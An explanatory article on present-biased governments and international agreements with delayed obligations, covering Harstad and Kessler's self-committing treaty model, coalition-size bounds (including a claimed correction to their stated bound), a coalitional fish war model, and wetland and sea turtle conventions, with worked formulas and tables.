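# Present-biased states and international agreements with delayed obligations

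## Present bias in governments and the basic treaty game

Many international agreements oblige governments to do something costly at a later date, such as cutting emissions by a target year or protecting a habitat. Present bias is the tendency to weigh today's costs and benefits more heavily than those of any later date. A present-biased government may welcome an obligation that will fall on its successors, because it wants the work done but does not want to do it itself. When the obligation falls due, the government then in office has the same reason to put it off. Economists have studied this problem in saving, public debt and climate policy. It also bears on proposals for a coordinated international pause in advanced AI development, which a government might support for next year but refuse for this year.

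The main formal treatment is Harstad and Kessler's *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (2024), published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2025. Others had already argued, mostly about trade policy, that a treaty can help a government bind itself at home. Harstad and Kessler combine that idea with a formal representation of present bias and the standard model of how many states join an environmental treaty.

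### The β–δ model

In most economic models a government multiplies a payoff one period away by a discount factor δ (delta), a payoff two periods away by δ², and so on. The drop in weight from each period to the next is always the same proportion, so the passing of time alone never changes the government's ranking of two plans. The β–δ model, or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, adds one more factor, β (beta), between 0 and 1:

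value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the payoff in the present period, u₁ the payoff in the next, and so on. The factor β multiplies each future payoff once, however distant. With δ = 0.9 and β = 0.6 the weights are 1, 0.54, 0.486, 0.437, so they drop sharply after the present period and gradually after that. With β = 1 the weight falls by the same proportion each period and the government is time-consistent, meaning that it will still prefer today's plan when the plan's date arrives. A period is best read as the time between one government's decision and the next decision that can undo it, which might be a budget year or a term of office.

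Suppose a government with δ = 1 and β = 0.6 is considering a measure that costs 10 and returns 16 one period later. If it acts today, it bears the full cost but values the return at only 0.6 × 16 = 9.6, so the measure is worth −0.4 and the government declines. If the measure starts next period, the government discounts both the cost and the return by 0.6, so the measure is worth 0.6 × (16 − 10) = +3.6 and the government favours it. But when next period arrives, the cost is immediate, the measure is again worth −0.4, and the government of that day declines too. A time-consistent government with the same δ would value the measure at +6 on either date and carry it out. More generally, the present-biased government will want to carry out later, but not now, any measure that costs 10 and returns between 10 and about 16.7 (10/0.6) one period later.

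A government's response depends on whether it foresees that its successors will also be present-biased. A naive government expects them to carry out the plan, so it announces the measure for next period, treats the 3.6 as secured, and sees no reason to give anything up for a guarantee. A sophisticated government foresees their bias, so a bare announcement is worth nothing to it, but a device that bound its successors would be worth up to 3.6. Economists usually model the sophisticated case as a game between successive decision-makers. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008), for example, assumes that no decision-maker can bind the next and that all of them know it. Harstad and Kessler's governments are also sophisticated in this sense, and they value a treaty because they do not trust their own successors.

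### Why a government might be present-biased

Harstad and Kessler mainly use turnover in office to explain why a government may be present-biased even if its citizens are not. A party in power can steer money towards its own projects, so a dollar is worth more to it in office than in opposition. If it delays spending on restraint for five years, the money may come from a budget its opponents control instead of one it controls now. The public benefit, such as cleaner air, reaches the party's supporters whoever governs. Moving the spending into the future therefore lowers its cost to the party without reducing the benefit in the same way.

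They show that this produces exactly the β–δ form, with

β = (b − (1 − p)Δ)/b

where b is the weight that a party in office puts on the cost of acting, p is the probability that it holds office in any given future period, and Δ (capital delta, unrelated to the discount factor δ) is the extra value of a dollar to a party in power compared with a party out of power. If b = 1, p = 0.5 and Δ = 0.4, then β = (1 − 0.5 × 0.4)/1 = 0.8. A party certain to stay in power (p = 1) has β = 1, and so does a party that cares equally about money in and out of office (Δ = 0). Frequent turnover and sharp polarisation both push β down. Harstad and Kessler add that Δ can also stand for corruption.

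This model reproduces the earlier example without assuming that anyone is impatient. If Δ rises to 0.8, β falls to 0.6. Let the public return be worth 9.6 to the party, whoever governs when it arrives. Paying 10 today gives the party a net payoff of −0.4. Paying next period costs it 10 if it is still in office and 2 if it is not, or 6 on average, so its expected net payoff is 3.6. Both payoffs are the same as in the earlier example.

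In the survey chapter *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, Harstad (2024) gives the formula β = (1 + pΔ)/(1 + Δ), which yields about 0.86 instead of 0.8 for the same p and Δ. The results differ only because the survey sets the value of a dollar out of office at 1, whereas the example above sets its value in office at 1. Substituting b = 1 + Δ into the first formula gives the second. Values of Δ therefore need to be converted before they are carried from one paper to the other. A more substantive limit is that p must be the same in every future period. Harstad notes that if holding office now makes a party more likely to hold it next time, preferences are still time-inconsistent but no longer take the simple β–δ form.

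Governments can also be present-biased for reasons other than turnover. Harstad and Kessler point to the large body of evidence, following work by the economist David Laibson, that individuals are present-biased, which would include officials. A government may also become present-biased by averaging the preferences of citizens who are each time-consistent. If half of them have a discount factor of 0.9 per period and half have one of 0.5, the average weight on a payoff is 0.7 one period away, 0.53 two periods away and about 0.43 three periods away, so it falls by 30%, then 24%, then 19%. These weights decline more smoothly than under β–δ discounting, but they can produce the same kind of reversal.

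Time inconsistency can also arise from the succession of generations. In Phelps and Pollak's 1968 model, each generation cares about its descendants, but less than about itself, which gives β–δ weights directly. Ekeland and Lazrak derive time inconsistency without this partiality. In their model, the government adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone alive and everyone yet to be born, and each citizen discounts at a constant rate. The government only looks forward, so it drops the preferences of people who have died, and its objective shifts as the population turns over. The inconsistency disappears if the government discounts at the same rate as its citizens.

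Economists who study budget rules often simply assume that governments are present-biased. *Trading budget deficits for public investment*, by Bergmann and Moretti, does so to work out which deficit limits suit such a government. Harstad and Kessler's treaty results hold whenever governments maximise the β–δ sum, whatever the reason. The reason does affect which governments are biased, though. If political turnover causes the bias, a secure autocrat should show little of it and a minister in a shaky coalition a good deal, whereas both should show it if the cause is human impatience.

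### The ordinary treaty game

Economists usually model how states form a treaty as a two-step game. Each state first decides independently whether to join. The members then set their obligations to maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself. What a state does without a treaty is called business as usual. Outsiders also benefit from the cleaner air but pay nothing for it.

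A coalition is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In a deep agreement, each member does what is best for all members together. A state that leaves gains by escaping this obligation, but it loses because the remaining members stop taking its welfare into account and slightly reduce their own efforts. Stability depends on whether the gain or the loss is larger.

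Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works this out for a purely global problem, with time-consistent states and a cost of restraint that rises with its square. Let c be the harm that one unit of emissions does to each state, and b the steepness of the cost. In a coalition of m members each member restrains itself by (m − 1)c/b beyond business as usual. If one leaves, it saves a net cost proportional to (m − 1)²/2. Each of the m − 1 who remain relaxes by c/b, which costs the leaver an amount proportional to m − 1. With b and c both set to 1:

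| Members before one leaves | Extra restraint by each member | Net cost the leaver saves | Loss to the leaver as the others relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 9 |

With three members, the two columns are equal, so a member is indifferent between staying and leaving. With four or more, a member gains by leaving, and with ten the gain is large. The saving from leaving grows with the square of the coalition's size and the loss only linearly, so no large coalition is stable. The stable sizes are zero, two and three. Zero is stable because a state that joins alone changes nothing. Both columns scale with c²/b, so b and c cancel out of the comparison, and making the problem more harmful does not enlarge the stable coalition.

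Harstad credits this small-coalition result to several papers from the early 1990s, including Hoel's *International environment conventions* (1992) and Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, which found that only a small number of countries decide to cooperate. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) modeled the problem both as a one-off choice to join and as a repeated game. In both cases, it concluded that treaties can do little to improve on non-cooperation when many countries share the resource.

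The number three is less reliable than the reasoning behind it, because it depends on linear harm and quadratic cost, and other functional forms give other numbers. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi, 2002) solved the main model of this literature and found stable coalitions of two, three or four when there are at least five countries. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) used a linear version of the prisoners' dilemma and found that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others. The two-step game also favours a state that leaves, since it assumes that the others continue without it and that none of them reconsiders its membership.

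Real treaties are often much larger, and the economists Kolstad and Toman called the mismatch a paradox. Part of the mismatch comes from how parties are counted. Of the many parties to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Harstad counts only 37 that committed to cut emissions, and one of these, Canada, withdrew in 2011. Harstad and Kessler add that developing countries ratified with no binding limit and that several East European states had very lax ones. The 36 countries that remained after Canada left are still many more than the three in the basic game.

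### The Harstad and Kessler model

Harstad and Kessler keep the two-step game but change the states that play it. There are n identical countries and infinitely many periods. Each country emits something that is useful to it now and harmful later. One unit of emissions adds γ (gamma) to the stock of pollution at home in the next period and ε (epsilon) to the stock in every other country. Some of the stock decays each period. The spillover ratio, ε/γ, ranges from 0 for a purely domestic problem to 1 for a fully global one. The ratio for climate change is 1, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. For a wetland that shelters a few migratory birds, it is near 0.

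Every country has a level of emissions it would choose if pollution did not matter. Its restraint, a, is the distance below that level, and restraint costs (b/2)a², so that the first cuts are cheap and later ones increasingly dear. Each unit of the stock does constant harm c per period. Write C for the total harm that one unit does over its lifetime, discounted by δ and allowing for decay. Three quantities then describe a world without a treaty:

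- Business as usual is a = γδC/b. A government weighs the full cost of restraint today against the later harm at home, and ignores the harm abroad.
- The restraint that the same government would like from its successors is γδC/(βb). This is larger whenever β is below 1, because the government gives a future cost only β times the weight of a present one.
- The best plan for all countries together, judged from the standpoint of the governments in office at the start, is (γ + (n − 1)ε)δC/(βb).

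Suppose business-as-usual restraint is 10 units, there are 20 countries, the spillover ratio ε is 0.1 and β is 0.8. Each government restrains itself by 10 but wishes its successors would manage 12.5. The jointly best plan would require 36.25 from each country. The gap between 10 and 12.5 is a purely domestic failure and would remain if ε were zero. Most of the rest is the familiar problem of harm to others. Calling the domestic gap a failure depends on the standpoint chosen. Someone who sided with the later governments, which have to bear the burden, would not count their reluctance as a failure.

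Under business as usual, Harstad and Kessler let governments respond only to the current stocks, which rules out threats and rewards based on past behaviour. Because each unit of pollution does the same harm however much there already is, a country's best choice does not depend on what the others do. Countries outside a treaty therefore stay at business as usual whatever the members promise. This simplifies the algebra but leaves out the concern that one country's cuts will encourage another to emit more.

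The treaty works as follows. In period 0 every government decides whether to sign. The members agree on duties that apply from period 1 onwards, for good, and for now the model takes their compliance for granted. A deep agreement with m members sets each member's restraint at

a(m) = (γ + (m − 1)ε)δC/(βb)

which is the future restraint that each government wanted from its own successors, plus an allowance for the harm done to the m − 1 other members. No signatory pays anything in the period in which it signs. If β = 1 the limit of three members returns, whatever the spillover ratio. If β is below 1, part of what the treaty demands is something each government already wished to impose on its successors and could not, and more than three may join.

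## How many states join

A government deciding whether to stay in a deep agreement compares two streams of payoffs, both starting next period. Every later period looks alike in Harstad and Kessler's model, so it is enough to compare one of them. As one of m members, the state gets from that period

−(βb/2)a(m)² + δγC·a(m) + δεC(m − 1)·a(m)

plus whatever it gains from the restraint of outsiders. The first term is the cost of its own restraint, the second the benefit at home, and the third the benefit from the other m − 1 members. Only the cost carries β, because turnover makes later spending cheaper for the ruling party without making later clean air worth less to it.

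If the state leaves, it goes back to business as usual, a₀ = γδC/b, and the other members ease their duties from a(m) to a(m − 1). The leaver then gets

−(βb/2)a₀² + δγC·a₀ + δεC(m − 1)·a(m − 1)

plus the same gain from outsiders, who never react.

In the earlier example, business-as-usual restraint is 10 units, the spillover ratio is 0.1 and β = 0.8. If b = 1, one unit of restraint is worth 10 at home and 1 to each other country, and the signing government sees a future restraint of a units as costing 0.4a². The last column of the table is the difference between staying and leaving, per future period.

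| Members | Restraint by each | Extra cost of staying | Extra benefit at home | Benefit from others not relaxing | Net gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13.75 | 35.6 | 37.5 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 15 | 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16.25 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 3.75 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 82.5 | 75 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 8 | 21.25 | 140.6 | 112.5 | 8.75 | −19.4 |

The first row, a treaty with one member, shows the effect of present bias alone. The government uses the treaty to move its successors from 10 units to the 12.5 it wishes they would choose, and it values this at 2.5 per period even though no other country does anything. As membership grows, the treaty demands more restraint for the sake of the other members, which reduces this gain. A little of the gain remains with four members, but a fifth would lose by staying, so the stable size is four. For a time-consistent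 government, the gain would start at zero and the stable size would be three.

Harstad and Kessler describe the treaty as exploiting a weakness in domestic politics. The government accepts duties towards foreigners that it would otherwise refuse, because signing also binds its successors.

### The bound

Subtracting the second payoff from the first, and dividing by a positive constant, gives a condition for staying:

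(1 − β)² + 2(m − 1)(ε/γ)² − (m − 1)²(ε/γ)² ≥ 0

The first term is the value of binding one's successors, and it does not depend on how many others join. The second is the benefit of keeping the other members from relaxing, which grows in proportion to their number. The third is the cost of restraining oneself for their sake, which grows with the square of their number. With β = 1 the first term disappears, the spillover ratio cancels out, and the condition becomes m ≤ 3, as in the basic game. Otherwise it becomes

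m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β)²/(ε/γ)²)

This is smaller than the bound that Harstad and Kessler state, which is

m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²)

The two expressions differ only in whether the square applies to 1 − β or to β alone, but the difference is large. The payoffs above, which come from Harstad and Kessler's own appendix, lead to the first expression. The last step of the proof in the September 2024 version changes β² − 2β to −β², and these are equal only when β is 0 or 1. Harstad repeats the larger bound in his survey chapter. The worked example is an independent check. The stated bound allows eight members at β = 0.8, but in the table, each of the eight loses 19.4 per period by staying.

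| β | Largest coalition at ratio 0.1, stated bound | Largest coalition at ratio 0.1, from the payoffs | Largest coalition at ratio 1, either bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

After the correction, stronger present bias still never shrinks the coalition, and the effect is still larger when the harm is mostly domestic. But it takes more bias to enlarge the coalition. A mild bias of β = 0.9 doubles the coalition under the stated bound but adds no states under the corrected one.

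The effect is smaller because a government that wants 12.5 units from its successors and gets 10 is close to its preferred point, so its loss is small. The loss grows with the square of the gap, so halving the gap removes three quarters of the loss. A mildly biased government therefore has little to gain from a commitment device. A fourth state joins only if the spillover ratio is below about 0.58 × (1 − β), which is 0.12 for β = 0.8 and 0.29 for β = 0.5.

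Full participation is even harder to achieve. With ten countries and a ratio of 0.1, all ten can join under the stated bound if β is below about 0.61, but the payoffs imply that β must be below about 0.21.

When the harm is fully global, the coalition stays at three however biased the governments are. Even as β approaches 0, both bounds reach only 3.41. Each government still benefits from the commitment, but the duty to restrain itself for every other member's sake is so heavy that a fourth member would lose by joining. Climate change has a ratio of 1, so this result cannot explain why 195 parties joined the Paris Agreement of 2015. Harstad and Kessler offer an explanation of why that agreement would survive an American exit, but it relies on treaties whose duties do not grow with membership.

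By contrast, every state joins when the problem has almost no spillovers. Such a treaty mostly commits each government's successors to what that government already wanted from them. Between these extremes, present bias produces some real cooperation. At β = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.1, with business as usual still at 10, each of seven members restrains itself by 32 units. Each already wanted 20 of those units from its successors, and the other 12 are for the benefit of the other members.

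### If a government can bind its successors at home

The extra members join because a treaty lets a government commit its successors to a policy, which it cannot do through domestic politics. Harstad and Kessler show that if each government could do this by itself, the largest deep agreement would again have three members, and no state would join a treaty with fixed duties.

In the example, a government that can write 12.5 units into domestic law already gets the 2.5 per period that a treaty with one member was worth. It keeps this gain if it stays outside the treaty, so 2.5 must be subtracted from every figure in the last column of the table. The net gain from staying in the treaty is then exactly zero with three members and −1.9 with four.

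Partial commitment at home has a similar effect. If a domestic law brought successors halfway, to 11.25 units, a treaty could supply only the remaining quarter of the commitment value, and the fourth member would no longer join.

Harstad and Kessler infer from the large treaties we observe that domestic commitment must be difficult. This inference depends on their explanation of those treaties being correct, but they also argue for the conclusion directly. Suppose a government sets itself a rule under which any breach has a costly consequence later, and its successor breaks the rule. The government after that would rather skip the consequence and announce a new rule, and it needs nobody's permission. Because governments foresee this, none of them fears the consequence. A treaty makes starting over harder because the other parties have a say.

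Harstad reviews several things a government can do at home, without relying on punishment, to get its successors to cut emissions. It can invest in clean technology, which makes it cheaper for them to do so. It can support renewable energy firms, which then lobby to keep the policy. If each extra tonne does more harm the more there is already, it can even, perversely, pollute more today so that its successors will feel obliged to pollute less. Where the first two work well, present bias should add few members to a treaty.

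### Shared fish stocks without commitment

Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025), in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, also find that present bias can enlarge coalitions, but in their model nobody can commit to anything. The "great fish war" is a standard model, which the economists Levhari and Mirman published in 1980, of countries that fish the same waters. Each of M countries chooses how much to catch each period, and its payoff is the logarithm of its catch. The remaining fish regrow according to

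next stock = (stock − total catch)^α

where the stock is measured as a share of its unfished level, and α lies between 0 and 1. The closer α is to 1, the more slowly the stock recovers.

Coalition members choose their catches together in each period, and outsiders choose alone. A coalition cannot fix its own future catches. It knows that next period it will again be present-biased and will again fish more than it would like from today's standpoint. Write k for αδ/(1 − αδ), which is large when countries are patient and the stock recovers slowly. The share of the stock that all countries together take each period is

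- M/(M + βk) if nobody cooperates,
- 1/(1 + βk) if everybody does,
- (M − m + 1)/(M − m + 1 + βk) if m of them form a coalition.

The third formula is the first with the coalition counted as one country. Each outsider catches m times as much as each member. A lower β raises the total catch in every case, including full cooperation, so the coalition reduces the harm that countries cause one another without removing its members' own present bias.

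Take four countries with α = δ = 0.95, so that k is about 9.26. The formulas give the following:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total catch if all four cooperate | 9.8% | 17.8% |
| Total catch after one leaves | 17.8% | 30.2% |
| Total catch without cooperation | 30.2% | 46.4% |
| The leaver's catch, before and after leaving | 2.4%, then 8.9% | 4.4%, then 15.1% |
| The leaver's long-run catch, relative to staying | 62% | 15% |

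In both columns, the leaver's catch immediately rises to about three and a half times its previous level. The stock then shrinks, and in the long run the leaver catches less than if it had stayed. When countries are time-consistent, the leaver loses 38% of its long-run catch, which is not enough to keep the coalition together. When β = 0.5, it loses 85%, and the coalition of four is stable.

Alderborn and Marín-Solano explain this by two opposing effects. Joining reduces a country's catch now and later, whereas the extra fish arrive only later, so a present-biased country should be less willing to join. But a country joins to make the other members fish less, and this is worth more when they are present-biased and would otherwise fish heavily. The second effect is stronger over most of the range of β, but the first is stronger at extremely low values.

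The comparison point is a result the economist Kwon published in 2006. When β = 1 and all countries move at once, no coalition of more than two is stable in this model, and a coalition of two is stable only if countries are patient and the stock recovers slowly.

### Two ways of measuring welfare

Whether a country gains by leaving depends on how one adds up its payoffs, and Alderborn and Marín-Solano use two methods. The first includes β, as a government in office would when judging its own prospects. The second leaves β out, as an observer without present bias would, though the countries still choose their catches with β. Alderborn and Marín-Solano regard the first as more realistic for membership decisions and use the second mainly because it allows simpler proofs.

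Without β in the sum, the coalition of all countries is stable whenever β is below some threshold, provided that αδ exceeds 1 − ln 2/ln M. If αδ is below this bound, the coalition is unstable at every β. With αδ = 0.9, the threshold for β is 0.85 for three countries, 0.64 for four and 0.52 for five.

With β in the sum, the coalition of all countries is stable if and only if

M ≤ ((2 + βk)/(1 + βk))^(1 + βk/(1 − δ(1 − β)))

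With α = δ = 0.95, which leaves αδ almost unchanged, this holds for three countries when β is between 0.004 and 0.84, for four between 0.007 and 0.62, and for five between 0.009 and 0.50. For twenty countries, it holds only when β is between 0.05 and 0.12.

The main finding, that a strong bias can make the coalition of all countries stable, holds on both measures, and the upper limits on β are nearly the same for small groups. The lower limits appear only when β is in the sum. The measures differ more for twenty countries, where the one without β makes full cooperation stable at any β below about 0.21. On both measures, full cooperation among twenty countries requires a very strong bias.

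The speed of recovery, α, also affects how many countries can cooperate fully. When δ = 0.99, β = 0.5 and the sum includes β, full cooperation requires an α of at least 0.79 among four countries, 0.89 among five and 0.96 among six. No value of α is high enough for seven. If the sum leaves out β, seven countries can cooperate fully, but only when α is above 0.996.

Smaller coalitions behave less regularly. For eight countries with δ = 0.97 and α = 0.96, and β again in the sum, Alderborn and Marín-Solano find these stable sizes:

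| Coalition size | Values of β at which it is stable |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.006 to 0.384 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | none |
| 4 | 0.294 to 0.327 |
| 3 | 0.027 to 0.033, and 0.327 to 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.014 to 0.027, and 0.468 to 0.995 |

At β = 0.35, coalitions of three and of eight are both stable. If three countries are cooperating, no fourth gains by joining alone, although all eight would stay if eight were cooperating. The model does not determine which of the two coalitions forms. Three sizes can be stable at once only at isolated values of β where some country is exactly indifferent.

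Most of this pattern remains if the calculation leaves β out of the sum. Full cooperation among the eight countries is then stable at any β below about 0.41, and coalitions of five to seven are still never stable, but the separate low-β ranges for two and three countries disappear. The finding that one size can be stable in two separate ranges of β therefore depends on the measure, and it concerns values of β so low that few governments are likely to have them.

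Cooperation is easier if the coalition sets its catch first and outsiders respond. With δ = 0.99 and β = 0.5, full cooperation among up to seven countries is then stable for every α, on both measures. Alderborn and Marín-Solano prove that, when β is left out of the sum, a low enough β always makes the coalition of all countries the only stable one. When β is included, they rely on numerical cases, which agree closely with this result.

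Both measures have a more serious limitation. The stability test treats each country's choice to join the coalition or stay out as permanent, even though the model's coalitions cannot commit to their catches. A present-biased government would presumably be more tempted to overfish this season and rejoin the next, which the model does not allow.

### How the two mechanisms differ

In Harstad and Kessler's model, a state joins a treaty because of its effect on the state's own successors, whereas in the fishing model it joins because of the coalition's effect on other countries' catches. Joining in the fishing model leaves the state's successors just as biased. This leads to three differences that affect which results carry over to other problems.

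A deep agreement needs to be binding. If its members could reset their duties every period, as members of the fishing coalition do, the present-biased governments in office would set them lower each time, and the agreement would lose its commitment value. The fishing coalition survives without binding duties because it never had commitment value.

Spillovers also have different effects in the two models. Fish that one country takes are lost to everybody, so the fishery is roughly a fully global problem, yet all countries can end up cooperating. In Harstad and Kessler's model, present bias has no effect when harm is fully global. The difference probably comes from how the models treat harm. Harstad and Kessler assume that each unit of pollution does the same harm, so one state's departure changes only the duties of the remaining members. In the fishery, a departure damages a stock that regrows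 from what is left, so the damage compounds. Pollution with similar thresholds or feedbacks might behave more like the fishery, though neither model covers that case.

The third difference is foresight. A naive government would see no reason to sign a self-committing treaty. In the fishing model, naive and sophisticated governments catch the same amount because payoffs are logarithmic, so the catches in the table do not depend on foresight.

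Neither model gives much support to the idea that mild present bias produces large treaties. In the fishery model, β = 0.9 is not enough to sustain even a three-country agreement when α = δ = 0.95. In the treaty model, it is not enough to bring in a fourth member when the spillover ratio is 0.1.

### Other explanations of large treaties

Economists have proposed many other reasons why treaties are larger than the basic game predicts, and most do not depend on present bias. The simplest is that real treaties require less of their members. In slides titled *International Climate Action*, Harstad (2023) assumes that each member gives other members' interests a weight w between 0 and 1. The largest coalition is then 1 + 2/w, rounded down, which is three when w = 1, five when w = 0.5 and 21 when w = 0.1. Each member's contribution stays the same as w falls, so the larger coalition contributes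 more in total. A coalition as large as the Paris Agreement, which has 195 parties, would require a w of about 0.01.

Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion for a public good that countries build up over time. Loose agreements attract many members and produce higher welfare than strict ones, although they do not last as long when the time horizon is finite. With a finite horizon, membership also grows over time.

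Modest duties and present bias can work together. Adding the weight w to Harstad and Kessler's payoffs changes the limit to

m ≤ 1 + (1 + √(1 + (1 − β)²/(ε/γ)²))/w

With w = 0.1 and a spillover ratio of 0.1, a fall in β from 1 to 0.8 raises the largest coalition from 21 to 33. With a ratio of 1, the same fall leaves the coalition at 21. For a global problem, then, the coalition is large because the duties are modest, and present bias has almost no effect.

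The basic game's assumption that the remaining members stay together when a state leaves matters just as much. In *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022) assume instead that each country works out how the others would regroup. If a state leaves, the remaining group may not be viable and may break up into smaller ones, which makes leaving less attractive. In a version of their model with very patient governments and only exhaustible fuel, the stable sizes belong to the sequence 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, in which each number from 7 on is the sum of the three before it, as long as there are fewer than 78 countries. Several coalitions can exist side by side, and the result holds even if countries can renegotiate their membership. Alderborn and Marín-Solano report that farsighted countries also cooperate much more widely in the fishing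 model without present bias.

This explanation and Harstad and Kessler's imply different responses when a member leaves. If members stay in a large treaty because they fear its collapse, one departure should make the others reconsider. If each member is there to bind its own successors, the others should stay. Kyoto did not collapse when Canada left in 2011, which fits the second explanation a little better, but members facing a fixed five-year commitment period might have stayed anyway.

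A third group of explanations relies on commitment but not on present bias. In Harstad's survey chapter, firms can invest to make emission cuts cheaper, but an organised industry refuses because it knows that the government will require smaller cuts if costs stay high. A treaty that commits the government to large cuts makes the investment worthwhile. The largest coalition is then 2 + √(1 + V), where V is twice the net value of the investment divided by the square of each country's benefit from one unit of cuts. Harstad and Kessler's limit has the same form, with V = (1 − β)²/(ε/γ)². When the harm is fully global, V cannot exceed 1 in their case but can in the lobbying case, so a wish to withstand industry pressure could support a large climate treaty where present bias cannot. This result requires that the industry cannot block the signature itself, and Harstad notes that coalition size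 is quite different when lobbies can influence the decision to join.

Governments might also sign weak treaties to improve their chances of re-election, or join because members impose trade sanctions on outsiders. Repeated negotiation can also increase participation. Colombo and colleagues describe a model by Kovác and Schmidt in which failure to sign a long-term treaty today leads to a costly delay and a new round of talks. The prospect of a better agreement later can make a large coalition possible, because a state that refuses to join now may only postpone the treaty instead of free-riding on it. Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, attributes the difference in participation between Kyoto and Paris partly to the bargaining procedure, because Kyoto's parties negotiated cuts jointly while Paris lets each country propose its own.

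Most of these explanations can be true at once, and the number of signatories cannot distinguish them, but they predict large treaties for different problems. Present bias should matter most where much of the benefit stays at home, as with wetlands or nesting beaches, and where governments change often and have no good way to bind their successors. For a harm that crosses borders freely, the more plausible reasons for a large, deep agreement are the fear that it would collapse, the threat of sanctions, or the need to withstand a domestic lobby. Otherwise, a treaty with many members probably requires little of them.

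## How strict an agreement present-biased states accept

In a deep agreement, each new member leads the others to restrain themselves a little more, which is why a time-consistent state joins. Many treaties, which Harstad and Kessler call conventions, instead give every member the same duty regardless of how many states sign. Signing a convention changes only the signatory's own conduct, so in the standard theory no state would sign one that requires more than business as usual.

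In the model, a neutral arbitrator proposes a duty of (1 + α) times business-as-usual restraint, so α = 0.5 means 50% more restraint than business as usual. Any country can sign in any period, and its duty begins in the next period and is permanent.

### The strictest duty a state will sign

Other countries behave the same way whether or not a government signs, so it only has to compare its own future costs and benefits. Restraint of a units in a future period is worth

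δγC·a − (βb/2)a²

to it. Business as usual is a₀ = γδC/b, so δγC equals b·a₀. Putting a = (1 + α)a₀ into the formula and subtracting the value at a₀ gives the gain from signing, per future period:

b·a₀²·α·(1 − β(1 + α/2))

For a positive α, the government signs as long as the bracket is not negative, which means

α ≤ α* = 2(1 − β)/β

A time-consistent government has an α* of zero. It already restrains itself exactly as much as suits it, so any increase is a loss. The limit is 22% above business as usual at β = 0.9, 50% at β = 0.8 and 200% at β = 0.5. With business as usual at 10 units and b = 1, the gain from signing per future period is:

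| Duty in the convention | β = 1 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 12.5 | −3.1 | 2.5 | 10.9 |
| 15 | −12.5 | 0 | 18.8 |
| 20 | −50 | −20 | 25 |
| 30 | −200 | −120 | 0 |

Each biased government gains most at half of α*, where the duty equals the restraint it wishes its successors would choose. That duty is 12.5 units at β = 0.8 and 20 at β = 0.5. A stricter duty reduces the gain, which reaches zero at α*. For β = 0.8, the arbitrator can use the range between 12.5 and 15 units to obtain restraint that benefits other countries. At 15 units, a government gains nothing from its own signature. But with 20 countries and a spillover ratio of 0.1, all 20 face the same choice and sign, and each gains 95 per period from the extra restraint of the other 19.

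The spillover ratio does not appear in α*, so a convention on a fully global problem can attract as many states as one on a local problem. Mild bias also matters more for α* than for the size of a deep agreement, because α* shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − β as bias weakens, while the value of commitment shrinks with (1 − β)². But at β = 0.9 the best possible convention is worth about 1% of a government's payoff per period, and a modest political or administrative burden from signing would cancel that gain.

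### Wetlands and sea turtles

Harstad and Kessler give two examples. The Ramsar Convention on Wetlands came into force in 1975 with 23 countries, by their count, and now has 172 parties. A country that joins must designate at least one of its wetlands for protection. The Inter-American Convention for the Protection and Conservation of Sea Turtles took effect in 2001 with 11 countries and now has 16. Its members agree to protect nesting habitat and to prevent the capture of turtles and trade in their eggs. In both cases, the treaty text stayed largely the same as membership grew, and much of the benefit of protection goes to the country that provides it.

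Both features fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. Designating one wetland is a light duty, and a government may choose a site it already intended to protect. The Ramsar Convention also offers its parties support and resources, which would attract a time-consistent state too. The model also doesn't explain why membership grew over decades. In the model, the gain from signing is the same in every period, so any state that will ever sign should sign at the start, unless its politics or the value of its wetlands changes.

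### Whether a convention can reach the joint optimum

Harstad and Kessler state that a convention can deliver the restraint that is best for all n countries together if

β ≤ 1/(1 + (n − 1)ε/2γ)

Ten governments will sign a convention as strict as the optimum only if β is at most about 0.69 when the spillover ratio is 0.1, or about 0.18 when it is 1. The optimum here is what the ten would jointly choose in a period in which they themselves had to pay. Harstad and Kessler instead define it from the standpoint of the governments in office at the start. If business as usual is 10 units, β is 0.69 and the ratio is 0.1, the strictest convention the ten will sign asks for 19 units. That equals the optimum by the first definition, but the optimum by Harstad and Kessler's is 27.5 units.

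With that definition, their own payoffs lead to a much harsher condition:

β ≤ 1 − (n − 1)ε/γ

For ten countries, β must then be at most 0.1 when the ratio is 0.1, and no value of β is low enough when the ratio is 1. A stronger bias makes governments accept a stricter duty, but it also makes them want their successors to do more, so the gap between what they accept and what they want narrows slowly. The stated condition holds only if one measures the optimum by the later governments' standard.

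On either definition, conventions do badly on global problems unless the bias is extreme. At β = 0.8 and a ratio of 1, ten governments will agree to 15 units each, while the joint optimum is 100 units each by the later governments' standard and 125 by the signing governments' standard.

### Broad and shallow treaties against narrow and deep ones

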